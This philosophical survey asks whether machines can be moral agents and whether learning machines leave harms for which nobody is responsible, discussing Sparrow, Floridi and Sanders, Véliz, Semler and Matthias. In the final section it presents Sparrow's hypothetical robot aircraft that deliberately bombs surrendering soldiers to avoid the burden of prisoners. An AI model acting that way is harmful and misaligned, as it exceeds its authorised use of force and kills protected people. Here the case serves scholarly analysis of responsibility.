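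Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant recommended. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he lets an engineer at a reliable garage decide how to repair it.

Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish to rely on the advice he gets, although Brian and Charles would be foolish to ignore theirs. If the engineer turns out to be wrong, Charles can tell himself that he made a sensible choice. But if Adam comes to believe that he should have kept his father alive, he will feel remorse for what he did, and it will be no comfort that he used the best app available.

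Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Nobody can take over Adam's decision in the way that anyone could do Brian's sum for him. Adam can still choose wrongly. Sparrow thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, since otherwise Adam would have nothing to agonise about.

Sparrow also claims that the force of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. Gaita observes that some people "have something to say" on a subject and others don't, even if they use the same words. Sparrow says this is why a remark can be profound when a wise person makes it and banal when printed on a tea towel.

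Gaita adds that being shallow or sentimental is a way of being wrong about a moral question, not just a cause of error. An accountant may get a sum wrong because she is tired, but her tiredness isn't part of the mistake. If Adam were sentimental about his father, his sentimentality would itself be a mistake, whatever he decided.

### Is it wrong to take a moral view on trust?

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined a similar app that would guide people through moral problems the way Google Maps guides them through New York. Philosophers call this kind of reliance deference. As Matheson defines it, one person defers to another about a claim if she comes to believe it merely because the other person does. Deferring to a botanist about whether a tree is an elm is fine, but many philosophers feel uneasy about moral deference. *A plea for moral deference*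 lists some of their words for it, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

Gudmunsen discusses an example from Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor accepts this without further thought. People who object to this are called pessimists about moral testimony. They usually don't mind if Eleanor asks her friend for facts about farming, or takes her advice and then thinks it over. They also don't object to children learning morals from their parents.

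Pessimists disagree about what Eleanor did wrong. Hills thinks she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she may fail to see that eating chicken is wrong too. Howell thinks her new belief doesn't fit the rest of her character. Andreas Mogensen thinks she is inauthentic because she lives by beliefs that don't express who she is. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa think the difficulty is that people can rarely tell who has better moral judgement than they do. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the related explanation that moral deference looks suspicious because it is deference to an equal.

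If the only difficulty is finding someone better to ask, an app with a proven record would remove it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities partly because they have proved reliable. Brian can check his app's arithmetic, but nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions, so the record of Adam's app shows only that it agrees with ethicists. If Hills is right, even a better record wouldn't help Adam, but an app that explained its answers might.

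Other philosophers defend moral deference. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so they must sometimes defer to someone more likely to be right. That seems correct in some ordinary cases. A father who knows he is always too harsh when he is angry may be wise to let his wife decide how to punish their son.

*Why You Ought to Defer* (Pearlman and Williams, 2022) argues for a duty to defer to marginalised people that is tied to their experience. For example, a restaurant owner who isn't sure whether it is demeaning to send wheelchair users in through the kitchen should probably take a wheelchair user's word for it. This supports Sparrow's claim that a person's life gives weight to what she says, but it also suggests that accepting someone else's moral verdict isn't always shallow.

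### From Adam to all machines

Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise aunt and obeyed her without asking why. The aunt would still be a moral agent, so Adam's mistake doesn't show that the app can't be moral. Sparrow needs a further argument, and he offers two, one about authority and one about remorse.

Sparrow argues that machines have no moral authority because they haven't led lives that could show they understand what is at stake. They also lack expressive faces and bodies. When people talk about serious matters, their eyes and tone of voice help others judge whether they mean what they say. In his view, a wise machine would have no way to distinguish itself from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine can give advice in the way a book can.

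But people learn a lot about morality from books, and from strangers whose lives they know nothing about. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague for drinking at work might read an anonymous comment asking whether she would want to know if he drove her children's bus. The question may change her mind, whoever wrote it. Sparrow agrees that the value of such advice, which offers a new way of looking at a dilemma, doesn't depend on its source, but he says it too often fails to move people. That may be true, but it's a much weaker claim than saying machines have nothing to offer. People can also judge a writer to be wise or glib without seeing her face, so they could presumably judge a machine's writing the same way, at least after reading enough of it.

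Still, one kind of advice depends on having lived through something similar. A woman who had to decide whether to let her own father die can tell Adam what it was like to live with the decision. If the app told him "I know how hard this is", that would be false. It could pass on what hundreds of people in his position had written, but then the advice would get its authority from their experience. This would be true even if users rated the app's advice more highly than a friend's.

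None of this applies to a machine that acts alone, because it isn't advising anyone. The rescue robot that has to choose between two rocks doesn't need to sound wise to the people on them. Humans can also act well without being good at giving advice. A man with nothing interesting to say about courage may still jump into a river to save a child.

Sparrow does use the argument about authority against machines that act. He says that no collection of texts or interviews could teach a machine ethics, because the words would lack the authority that gives moral advice its value. But a machine that learns from examples needs them to be right, whether or not it is moved by them.

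Sparrow's argument about remorse applies more directly. He thinks a decision belongs to someone, as Adam's belongs to Adam, only if we can sensibly imagine them feeling remorse for it. He struggles to imagine guilt ruining a machine's life or forgiveness transforming it. Following Wittgenstein, he says that we normally see other people's emotions in their faces and bodies rather than infer them from evidence. With a machine, no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether the output matches anything inside the machine. Sparrow thinks this doubt undermines the distinction between real and fake remorse in a machine, and therefore the idea that a machine feels remorse at all. He allows that an expressive body and a place in our daily lives might help a machine overcome the doubt, but suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine.

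But we judge remorse by later conduct as well as by faces. If a man apologises for shouting at a waiter and shouts again the next day, we doubt the apology however sorry he looked. People could also compare a machine's apologies with its later conduct. That wouldn't show that the machine felt anything, and a critic may insist that remorse has to be felt.

If Sparrow is right that machines can't feel remorse, that is a good reason to deny that they are moral agents in the strict sense, since it is hard to see what blaming them would achieve or mean. But they could still be morally competent. A surgeon incapable of remorse would be alarming, but she might still refuse to operate on a patient without consent, because it is the patient's body. Her refusal would matter a great deal to the patient, even though Sparrow would probably call it a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

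### Can anyone write down moral judgement?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) reach a similar conclusion without relying on faces or remorse. They argue that no machine can exercise moral judgement because people would first have to codify it, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles, and nobody can do that.

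The argument that moral judgement can't be codified draws on philosophers such as John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, following it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Dancy thinks that moral judgement doesn't rest on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. For instance, the fact that people will enjoy something is usually a reason to do it, but not if they are enjoying someone's humiliation.

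In his blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), John Danaher objects that the paper ignores machine learning, which lets a machine infer its own principles from cases.

This objection has become more persuasive since 2015, and it also shows that "codify" has two meanings. McDowell argues that nobody could write down rules of conduct that would work for a person with no moral sense. In a second sense, the developers of a trained language model have codified whatever it can do, because the model is a program, but they have done so as billions of numbers that nobody could read as principles. Similarly, nobody can list rules for recognising a friend's face, but software can recognise faces. The argument seems to use the second meaning in the premise that machines require a code, and the first in the premise that there can't be one.

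Purves and colleagues could reply that machines that learn from examples will also make mistakes in unexpected cases. They surely will, but so do people. How often each makes mistakes is a question for testing, whereas Purves and colleagues say that their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

Gudmunsen grants that no set of rules captures morality, but offers a different answer. In this thought experiment, engineers record a vast number of human moral decisions along with the circumstances of each. Their *Moral Decision Machine* gathers the facts about its own situation, finds a recorded one that is the same in all relevant respects, and does what the person in the record did. In a siege, it might begin by talking to the hostage-taker as a patient negotiator once did. If he refused to surrender, the situation would no longer match, and the machine might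 instead copy an aggressive negotiator who stormed the building. Gudmunsen admits that this could look erratic, but thinks the machine would respond to moral reasons roughly as well as people do.

No two sieges are exactly alike, so the difficulty is in separating relevant differences, such as a hostage's asthma, from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the front door. Gudmunsen suggests adjusting the matching until most people agree that it accounts for every relevant difference. But knowing which differences matter is a large part of moral judgement. If no rules capture it, the engineers can't write it into the matching either. They could have the machine learn it from examples, but then the reply to the argument again depends on machine learning, and the database isn't essential.

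### When a machine defers to people

Gudmunsen doesn't think the Moral Decision Machine would be a moral agent, because it defers. It treats the fact that someone acted a certain way as conclusive evidence that the act was right.

Whether the machine's deference is a problem depends on what is wrong with deference in general. If the fault is a lack of understanding, Gudmunsen thinks the objection doesn't apply to the machine, because anything that responds well enough to moral reasons understands them. This seems too generous, since a pupil who copies out a correct proof may not understand it. If the fault is the difficulty of identifying someone with better judgement, the objection doesn't apply either, because the machine is "morally blind" without its records and so is as justified in relying on humans as a blind person is in relying on directions. But if deferring undermines autonomy,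 as Mogensen's account suggests, the machine isn't autonomous or responsible, and so isn't a moral agent.

Gudmunsen thinks many other artificial systems may defer in this way, including those that learn from human feedback and, less clearly, language models that learn from human writing.

That stretches the idea of deference. Someone who learned about fairness from her parents isn't deferring to them when she uses it to settle a dispute they never heard of. A language model that meets a new case likewise has no recorded verdict to adopt. There may be other reasons to deny that the model governs itself, such as the fact that people designed it, but the source of someone's judgement doesn't determine whether they are using it.

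### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument is meant to work even if machines make decisions as good as ours. They describe two soldiers. One obeys the laws of war but enlisted because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. The other is a sociopath who gives moral reasons no weight. Both might kill only legitimate targets, but most people would be uneasy about sending them to war. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't take anything as a reason. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) disputes that responding to moral reasons requires consciousness.

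We may be uneasy about the two soldiers partly because of what they could do next. A man who hates the people he is fighting may stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching. A weapon has no hatred, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* discusses whether this might make it preferable to ordinary soldiers, who sometimes kill for bad reasons. But a machine's reasons matter too. If a weapon has learned to hold fire when it detects bright clothing, because the civilians in its training data wore it, it will make the right decisions at first but fail when it encounters civilians dressed in grey.

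Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and makes mistakes about the facts. A machine that can't use moral reasons picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to believe that the soldier's better reasons justify hitting fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred attacks.

Purves and colleagues accept that results like these could outweigh their objection, so they don't argue for an absolute ban. They also accept that the objection applies to landmines that choose whom to kill but not to ordinary ones, which kill whoever steps on them. They add that mines that choose would at least be better at sparing civilians. To people who have to cross the minefield, that surely matters more than whether the mines choose whom to kill.

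### What Adam can't hand over

Adam could reasonably ask the app what he might be overlooking, or what people in his position have later regretted. He could even follow its suggestion after thinking it over. But he would still have made the decision himself, because obeying the app is also a choice. If Zack survives and asks why his son kept him alive in such poor health, "the app told me to" will be a poor answer. Sparrow is right about this, though the same would be true if Adam had followed the wise aunt's advice.

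Many moral decisions are less personal than Adam's. When a bus crash fills an emergency department, a nurse who treats patients in the order the hospital's rules set isn't being shallow. Patients would probably be worse off if she consulted her conscience about each one. She can rely on the rules because other people thought them through beforehand and can be asked to defend them.

The rescue robot is more like the nurse than like Adam, and Sparrow's conclusion about responsibility fits it well. In 2007 he argued that there might be nobody to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon did, but he later concluded that if machines can't be ethical, their designers or users must answer for whatever the machines do, even in situations they couldn't anticipate. One can accept much of this conclusion without agreeing that machines can't be ethical. The harbour authority chose to send a robot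 and approved the rule it follows. If the robot saves the five, the family of the person on the other rock can demand an explanation from the authority, however good the robot's own reasons were.

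## Can something without a mind be a moral agent?

Sparrow argues that machines can't be moral agents, partly because they can't feel remorse. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had already argued that a moral agent doesn't need free will, feelings or any other mental states, a view they call "mind-less morality". Environmental ethics had persuaded many philosophers to count animals, and sometimes ecosystems, as moral patients, but few people had asked whether the class of moral agents should grow too.

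### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think people disagree about what counts as an agent because they look at different features of the same thing. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a later version of the article, Floridi illustrates this with a conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner. Ben, who likes tinkering, has noticed that the engine isn't original. Carole, an economist, says that spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car. Each person uses a different *level of abstraction*, a chosen set of features to observe and the range of possible values for each.

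Some levels are better than others for a given purpose. If we observe only that something affects its surroundings, we can't distinguish a woman who knocks down a wall from an earthquake that does the same. Floridi and Sanders therefore give three criteria for being an agent. *Interactivity* means the thing and its environment can act on each other. *Autonomy* means it can change its state without an outside prompt, which is a much weaker condition than self-government. *Adaptability* means experience can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn.

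### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi applies the criteria to Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. A person draws a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If Menace loses, the person removes a bead for each move it made. For each of those moves, the person adds one bead of the same colour after a draw and three after a win. The beads for bad moves gradually run out, and eventually Menace never loses.

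| What one observes | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the boxes and the instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who watches a single game can't tell that Menace learns. Over a series of games its results improve, so its rule for picking moves seems to change. But someone who can also look inside the boxes knows that the rule is always to draw a bead at random, and that only the number of beads changes.

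Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They judge it by a *threshold*. A formula turns the agent's observed features into a number, and the agent is good if that number stays within a tolerance that people have agreed on. Menace harms nobody by losing, but Floridi imagines a company that puts it in a computer game, which may not sell if the opponent is too easy to beat. If the company allows 200 games for learning, Menace is ethical if it stops losing by then and unethical if it needs 300. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it misfiles. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter that sorts 2,000 messages is good if it makes 15 mistakes and bad if it makes 30.

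It is odd to call a set of matchboxes unethical for playing noughts and crosses badly. The threshold measures how well a product works. People do the ethical thinking when they choose the tolerance.

A more serious difficulty is that agency depends on the level of abstraction. Floridi accepts that a program may be an agent at the level of users who can't see its code, but not at the level of someone who can. A company could then turn a moral agent into a mere tool by publishing its code, at least for people who read code. Similarly, other people could stop being moral agents for neuroscientists who fully understood the brain. Floridi could reply that these are the wrong levels for discussing morality. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises both the three criteria and the attempt to use levels of abstraction to show that artificial agents are moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial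 Agents* (2008) uses the same method to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders's main argument concerns two agents, H and W, who work in a hospital. H kills a patient and W cures one. Both respond to new information, could have acted differently, and have learned from earlier cases. One is a human and the other is a machine, but someone who observes only these features can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if the human is a moral agent, so is the machine.

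Floridi and Sanders agree with the obvious objection that nobody can sensibly blame a machine, but say that this concerns responsibility, which requires the right intentions. *Accountability*, in their sense, requires only being the source of the good or harm. This is much weaker than the usual sense, in which an accountable person must justify what she did when asked. In their sense, a dog that finds a lost hiker is accountable for the rescue, though the dog was only playing a game, and Oedipus is accountable for killing his father, though he tried hard to avoid it. People can also "censure" a machine without blaming it, by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, much as antivirus software deals with infected files.

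Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions, so nobody can be a moral agent without being responsible. Floridi's answer is that parents tell a toddler that hitting is wrong long before they consider her responsible. But they do it partly because they expect her to become responsible, and nobody corrects a spam filter in that hope. The example of Oedipus doesn't help Floridi either. Unlike a spam filter, Oedipus could act for moral reasons and be blamed for most of what he did, so he needed an excuse for killing his father, which was that he didn't know who his father was.

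Floridi and Sanders still make a useful distinction between finding the cause of a harm and assigning blame for it. After a train crash, investigators look for the cause and fix it, whether or not anyone deserves blame. If the cause is a program that has changed through learning, they need to find the program as well as the people who wrote it. But they could call the program the source of the harm, and it isn't clear what calling it a "moral agent" would add.

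### What happens to conscience?

Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, worries about what such redefinitions do to morality. He compares "morality" with "thinking". Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Beavers believes the meaning of "thinking" has shifted towards computation and no longer includes thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He gives the example of his phone, which may be smart but which he doesn't consider wise.

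The meaning of "morality" could change in the same way, because engineers have to work with what they can build. Kantian and utilitarian theories are hard to turn into software, partly because a machine must first work out which of the countless facts about a situation matter morally. Researchers have therefore moved towards mixed approaches and virtues, which they can assess by looking at behaviour. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a *Moral Turing Test*, which a machine passes if questioners can't tell its answers about morality from a person's. A machine can pass without a conscience, so if passing were enough to be moral, people wouldn't need a conscience to be moral either.

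When machines took over the work of human computers, people learned that long division doesn't require any understanding of numbers. They might likewise learn that a machine can keep promises when nobody is checking, and admit its mistakes, without a conscience. But researchers who leave conscience out of their account of moral agency because they can't build or test it haven't shown that moral agency doesn't require it.

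People also want more from a conscience than good behaviour. A woman whose brother has lied to her wants him to stop lying, but she also wants him to feel bad about having done it. It would be a loss if people stopped expecting that of one another, but the change in vocabulary probably won't cause it. Beavers's remark about his phone suggests that people can call a machine smart for years and still know what it lacks.

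### Moral entities

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, rejects the choice between calling computers moral agents and leaving them out of morality. Johnson, who later criticised the word "autonomous" with Verdicchio, takes five conditions for an action from the standard philosophical account:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
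3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, who can be helped or harmed.

Suppose a computer sends a signal that switches off a life-support machine. The signal is an outward event, the computer's internal state caused it, and it has an effect on a patient. Johnson agrees that computers can meet the last four conditions. She thinks they fail the first because they have no mental states. Even if they had mental states, she adds, they wouldn't have an intention to act, because that requires freedom.

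But unlike a falling rock, a computer is something people made for a purpose and put to use. Johnson says that when someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute, and all three need moral evaluation. The hospital should ask who wrote the software, why a single signal could stop the life support, and what the staff were relying on. She calls the computer a moral *entity*. Brey (2014) similarly proposes that artefacts are "moral factors" rather than moral agents.

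Johnson also argues that Floridi and Sanders chose the wrong level of abstraction, one that separates the machine from the people who design and use it. This is a good reason to look at those people, but it doesn't show that the machine isn't an agent as well, since a surgeon is an agent despite depending on a hospital, training and instruments.

The argument therefore depends on the first condition. Johnson points out that nearly all moral theories presume that humans are free, but this doesn't show that humans have a freedom that machines must lack. She also grants that a computer's internal states cause its behaviour and direct it rationally. Many philosophers of mind are *functionalists*, who think that a state is a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. They would say that a computer has intentions if its internal states play the right role. Someone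 who disagrees has to explain what else an intention needs.

### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks feeling is what's missing. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human but has no experiences. Véliz imagines *moral zombies*, which give to charity, betray their friends and apologise as humans do, but never feel pain, guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail. Her argument that neither can be a moral agent goes roughly like this:

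1. Moral agents govern themselves and answer to others for what they do.
2. Both require responding to moral reasons, as opposed to merely behaving in line with them.
3. A consideration is someone's reason only if it matters to her.
4. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So a being that can't feel pleasure or pain isn't a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and carries it for her. In Véliz's view, the robot is following an instruction, and the woman's aching arms aren't a reason for it to help because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. A moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt some. If Véliz is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents would need the consciousness that he reserved for full ethical agents.

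Véliz supports the argument with examples of what algorithms can't do. A killer robot can't become a pacifist, and a program that finds poor people for a worthless college to recruit can't resign in disgust. But these examples are about inflexibility, and a moral zombie, which behaves exactly like a human, would resign as often as a human does. Feeling doesn't guarantee flexibility either, since a cat feels pain but can't become a pacifist.

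So the argument rests on the third and fourth steps. Véliz appeals to David Hume, who held that beliefs never move us to act without passions. But Hume also described calm passions, which people know more by their effects than by how they feel. A woman may pay into a pension every month for thirty years without feeling anything about it, and the pension still matters to her. Véliz could reply that she would feel plenty if somebody stole it. She would, but that leaves open whether something could matter to a being that would try to get it back without feeling anything.

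Like Schiavi, Véliz also fears that the people behind an algorithm will escape blame if others treat it as a moral agent. This risk is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it doesn't show that a moral zombie is impossible.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler uses the same zombie to argue for the opposite conclusion. Semler uses "moral agent" in the strict sense, and so doesn't lower the standard as Floridi and Sanders do. Semler goes through four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none requires phenomenal consciousness.

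The first is *action*. On the usual view, an intentional action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of Semler's examples, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. In another, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She may enjoy sharing her knowledge, which is what she ultimately wants, but Semler argues that enjoyment caused by satisfying a desire can't be part of the desire.

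However, Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and their unfelt states might count as mental only for that reason. The philosopher John Searle held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On that view, a machine that is never conscious could not have beliefs. Semler answers, fairly, that the main theories of belief do not require this, but anyone who sides with Searle can still reject the argument at the first capacity.

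The second capacity is having *moral concepts*, such as pain and wrongness. Someone can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched any. Pain is a harder case, because part of the concept seems to be what pain feels like. But Semler says that when we think about other people's pain, we use a concept that doesn't depend on feeling pain ourselves.

Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody fully grasps "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman who can identify colours with a device but can't understand why some are calming. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects the brain. It would be too strict to say she has no concept of blue, since hardly anyone fully grasps any concept. This seems right, but it leaves open whether she understands blue as well as she needs to.

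The third capacity, *responsiveness to moral reasons*, consists of noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and changing the decision when the reasons change. Semler describes a man called Aleks who can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slower route that won't. A machine without feelings could notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and take that route once the bystander had left.

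Véliz says that an agent can respond to a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler points out that people often decide without such feelings, or against them. A teacher may like a pupil and still give his essay the low mark it deserves. If we learned that she had felt nothing while marking, nobody would conclude that she had ignored the quality of the essay.

The last capacity is *moral understanding*, which someone who merely follows moral rules may lack. Semler adopts Hills's account, in which a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. These are reasoning abilities, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires feeling.

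Many people would say that a moral agent also needs empathy. Semler distinguishes *cognitive* empathy, knowing what someone else feels, from *affective* empathy, feeling it too. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola argues that morality needs affective empathy, because psychopaths have cognitive empathy and still behave badly. But psychopaths may be moral agents who are bad people, or their problem may be poor self-control. Véliz also cites psychopaths as evidence, because those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But they do feel some pain, so they are weak evidence about a being that feels none.

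Véliz can still say that a moral agent must have felt *something*, even if not everything. Semler replies that our own experience often contributes less to our understanding than we suppose. Someone who has been sad, for example, would be wrong to think that this lets her understand depression. And people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain. Semler admits that this is partly speculation, since no known being understands morality and feels nothing, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary.

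They can say more than Semler allows. Pain is bad mostly because of how it feels. A zombie can say that kicking someone is wrong "because it hurts", but all it knows about pain is that people complain of it and try to avoid it. Similarly, a woman deaf from birth might learn from a textbook that a certain chord would ruin a piece of music. She could find the chord in the score and explain the theory, but she wouldn't fully grasp why the chord is ruinous. The octopus example doesn't remove this difficulty, because people who worry about octopuses know what it is like to suffer, even if they don't know what it is like to be an octopus.

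But many wrongs have little to do with pain. A zombie who was treasurer of a sailing club might refuse to hide its debts because the members had a right to know about them. It's hard to see what feeling pain would add to her understanding of that. So feeling nothing may leave a large gap in an agent's moral understanding without ruling it out altogether.

Semler also argues that a being without feelings could have a motive to be good, because it could want others to do well without feeling any pleasure. Most philosophers deny that humans act only for their own pleasure. A machine might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Semler concedes that the argument won't convince people who, like P. F. Strawson, think responsibility is based on emotions such as resentment and guilt.

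### Going round the question

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe propose a way to avoid the dispute. They would stop asking whether machines are really moral agents and ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents. Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She says people ask about moral agency because of what follows from it, such as whom to sue and whether to ask a machine's permission before changing it.

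But if those are the questions that matter, Behdadi and Munthe can fairly say we should ask them directly. A hospital considering giving a machine a vote on its ethics committee needs to know whether the machine gives good reasons, revises its answers when someone points out a mistake, and keeps information confidential. The hospital could learn all this without deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. Semler comes close to the same view about robot judges. Anyone who objects to such a judge sentencing people must explain why that particular decision needs someone conscious.

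Whether a machine has a mind still matters in some cases. If a committee wants to reprimand a machine for leaking a patient's name, it has to know whether the reprimand would have any effect. If the point of a reprimand is to make someone feel guilty, that depends on whether the machine can feel.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that people treat each other as moral agents because of how they appear when they interact, since nobody can look into another person's mind to check for free will. Courts also have to rely on appearance when they judge a defendant. Coeckelbergh concludes that we are justified in treating a robot as a moral agent to the extent that it appears to us as one. He calls this *virtual* agency, and says that it brings virtual responsibility and virtual blame.

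Virtual punishment would require only a robot that looked unhappy when people punished it. Coeckelbergh doubts that this would do any good, and thinks it might make society less humane. In 2009 he thought no robot appeared free or imaginative enough to be blamed, so people should blame the users and designers instead. Fluent conversation has since made it much easier for machines to appear free and imaginative.

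That points to a weakness in the account. We judge people by appearances because we take those appearances as evidence of something else. If a scan shows that a man's sudden cruelty came from a brain tumour, his family will probably judge him differently, even though the cruelty looked the same. Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, which is hard to explain unless there is a truth for them to match. Designers also choose how a machine appears. A company that wanted its product blamed for an accident could give it a sorrowful voice, and people would need evidence other than the voice to tell that they were being misled.

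### The night attendant

Suppose a machine that feels nothing looks after a care home at night. It has never done anything wrong. It notices when residents are in pain, keeps its promises to them, and tells their families the truth about falls. One night the manager orders it to sedate a noisy man so the others can sleep. It refuses, explaining that the drug would do him no good and that he hasn't agreed to take it.

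| | Is it a moral agent? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, but not a responsible one | It interacts, changes by itself, learns, and can do good or harm |
| Beavers | Its conduct isn't enough to show that | It may have no conscience |
| Johnson | No, it is a moral entity | It has no intention to act, and people act by means of it |
| Véliz | No | Nothing matters to it, so it has no moral reasons |
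| Semler | Yes, if it has the four capacities | It can refuse for a moral reason without feeling anything |
| Behdadi and Munthe | They would set the question aside | The home needs to decide which orders it may refuse |
| Coeckelbergh | Virtually, if it appears to be one | Residents and staff have only its appearance to go by |

Even for Semler, perfect behaviour doesn't settle the matter. The machine might have refused because its software blocks that drug after midnight, and then produced a fitting explanation. The staff could learn more by varying the case. If the man were in agony and asked for the drug himself, a machine that had refused for his sake would give it to him, or call a doctor who could.

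If the machine passed every such test, Semler would say it deserves credit for the refusal, while Johnson and Véliz would credit the people who built it. All three could still agree that the manager was wrong to give the order and that the home should keep the machine. If the home replaced it with a cheaper model that was just as good, Véliz would say that nobody had wronged the original machine. Semler might agree, since a moral agent that can't feel may not be a moral patient.

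A machine that never does wrong is hardest to fit into Coeckelbergh's account. If a resident who can't sleep asked whether it minded that she was in pain, it could truthfully say that it would do what it could to help and perhaps, if Semler is right, that it wanted her to feel better. But it couldn't let her believe that it was upset. It would have to tell her that it feels nothing, and it might then no longer appear to her as a moral agent.

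## Does AI leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

Floridi and Sanders think it makes no sense to blame a machine for the harm it does, and most of their critics agree. We could instead blame the people who built or used it, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that this is often unfair when the machine can learn. Nobody would then be responsible for some harms, even though somebody should be.

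### How the gap is supposed to arise

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its user and its manufacturer. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, Matthias says, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. This practice is based on the idea that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing (the *knowledge condition*) and can choose between alternatives in light of those facts (the *control condition*). A user who has read the operating manual normally meets both conditions, because she knows what the machine will do.

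Matthias thinks learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Suppose a lift in an office tower keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It might be possible to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually be the best achievable, but individual waits could still be long.

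Matthias argues that programmers have lost control in stages. In ordinary software, every error is a programmer's error, and someone can find the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can find a faulty line in what a neural network has learned, so programmers can only test the network from outside. A machine that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error, so it can't learn without making mistakes, and it may still be learning while people use it. An agent that moves around, physically or online, may also do harm where its makers can't see it.

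In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly, and has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime.

The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. Sparrow also says that if the aircraft really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable, since officers who order artillery fire are responsible when shells land off target, but it seems less fair the more freely the aircraft picks its own targets. Sparrow rules out the aircraft itself because holding someone responsible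 implies that punishment could make sense, and he thinks nothing counts as punishment unless the offender can suffer.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and control what caused it.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't foresee or control everything it does.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. So a learning machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible.
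5. Somebody ought to be responsible for harms of this kind.

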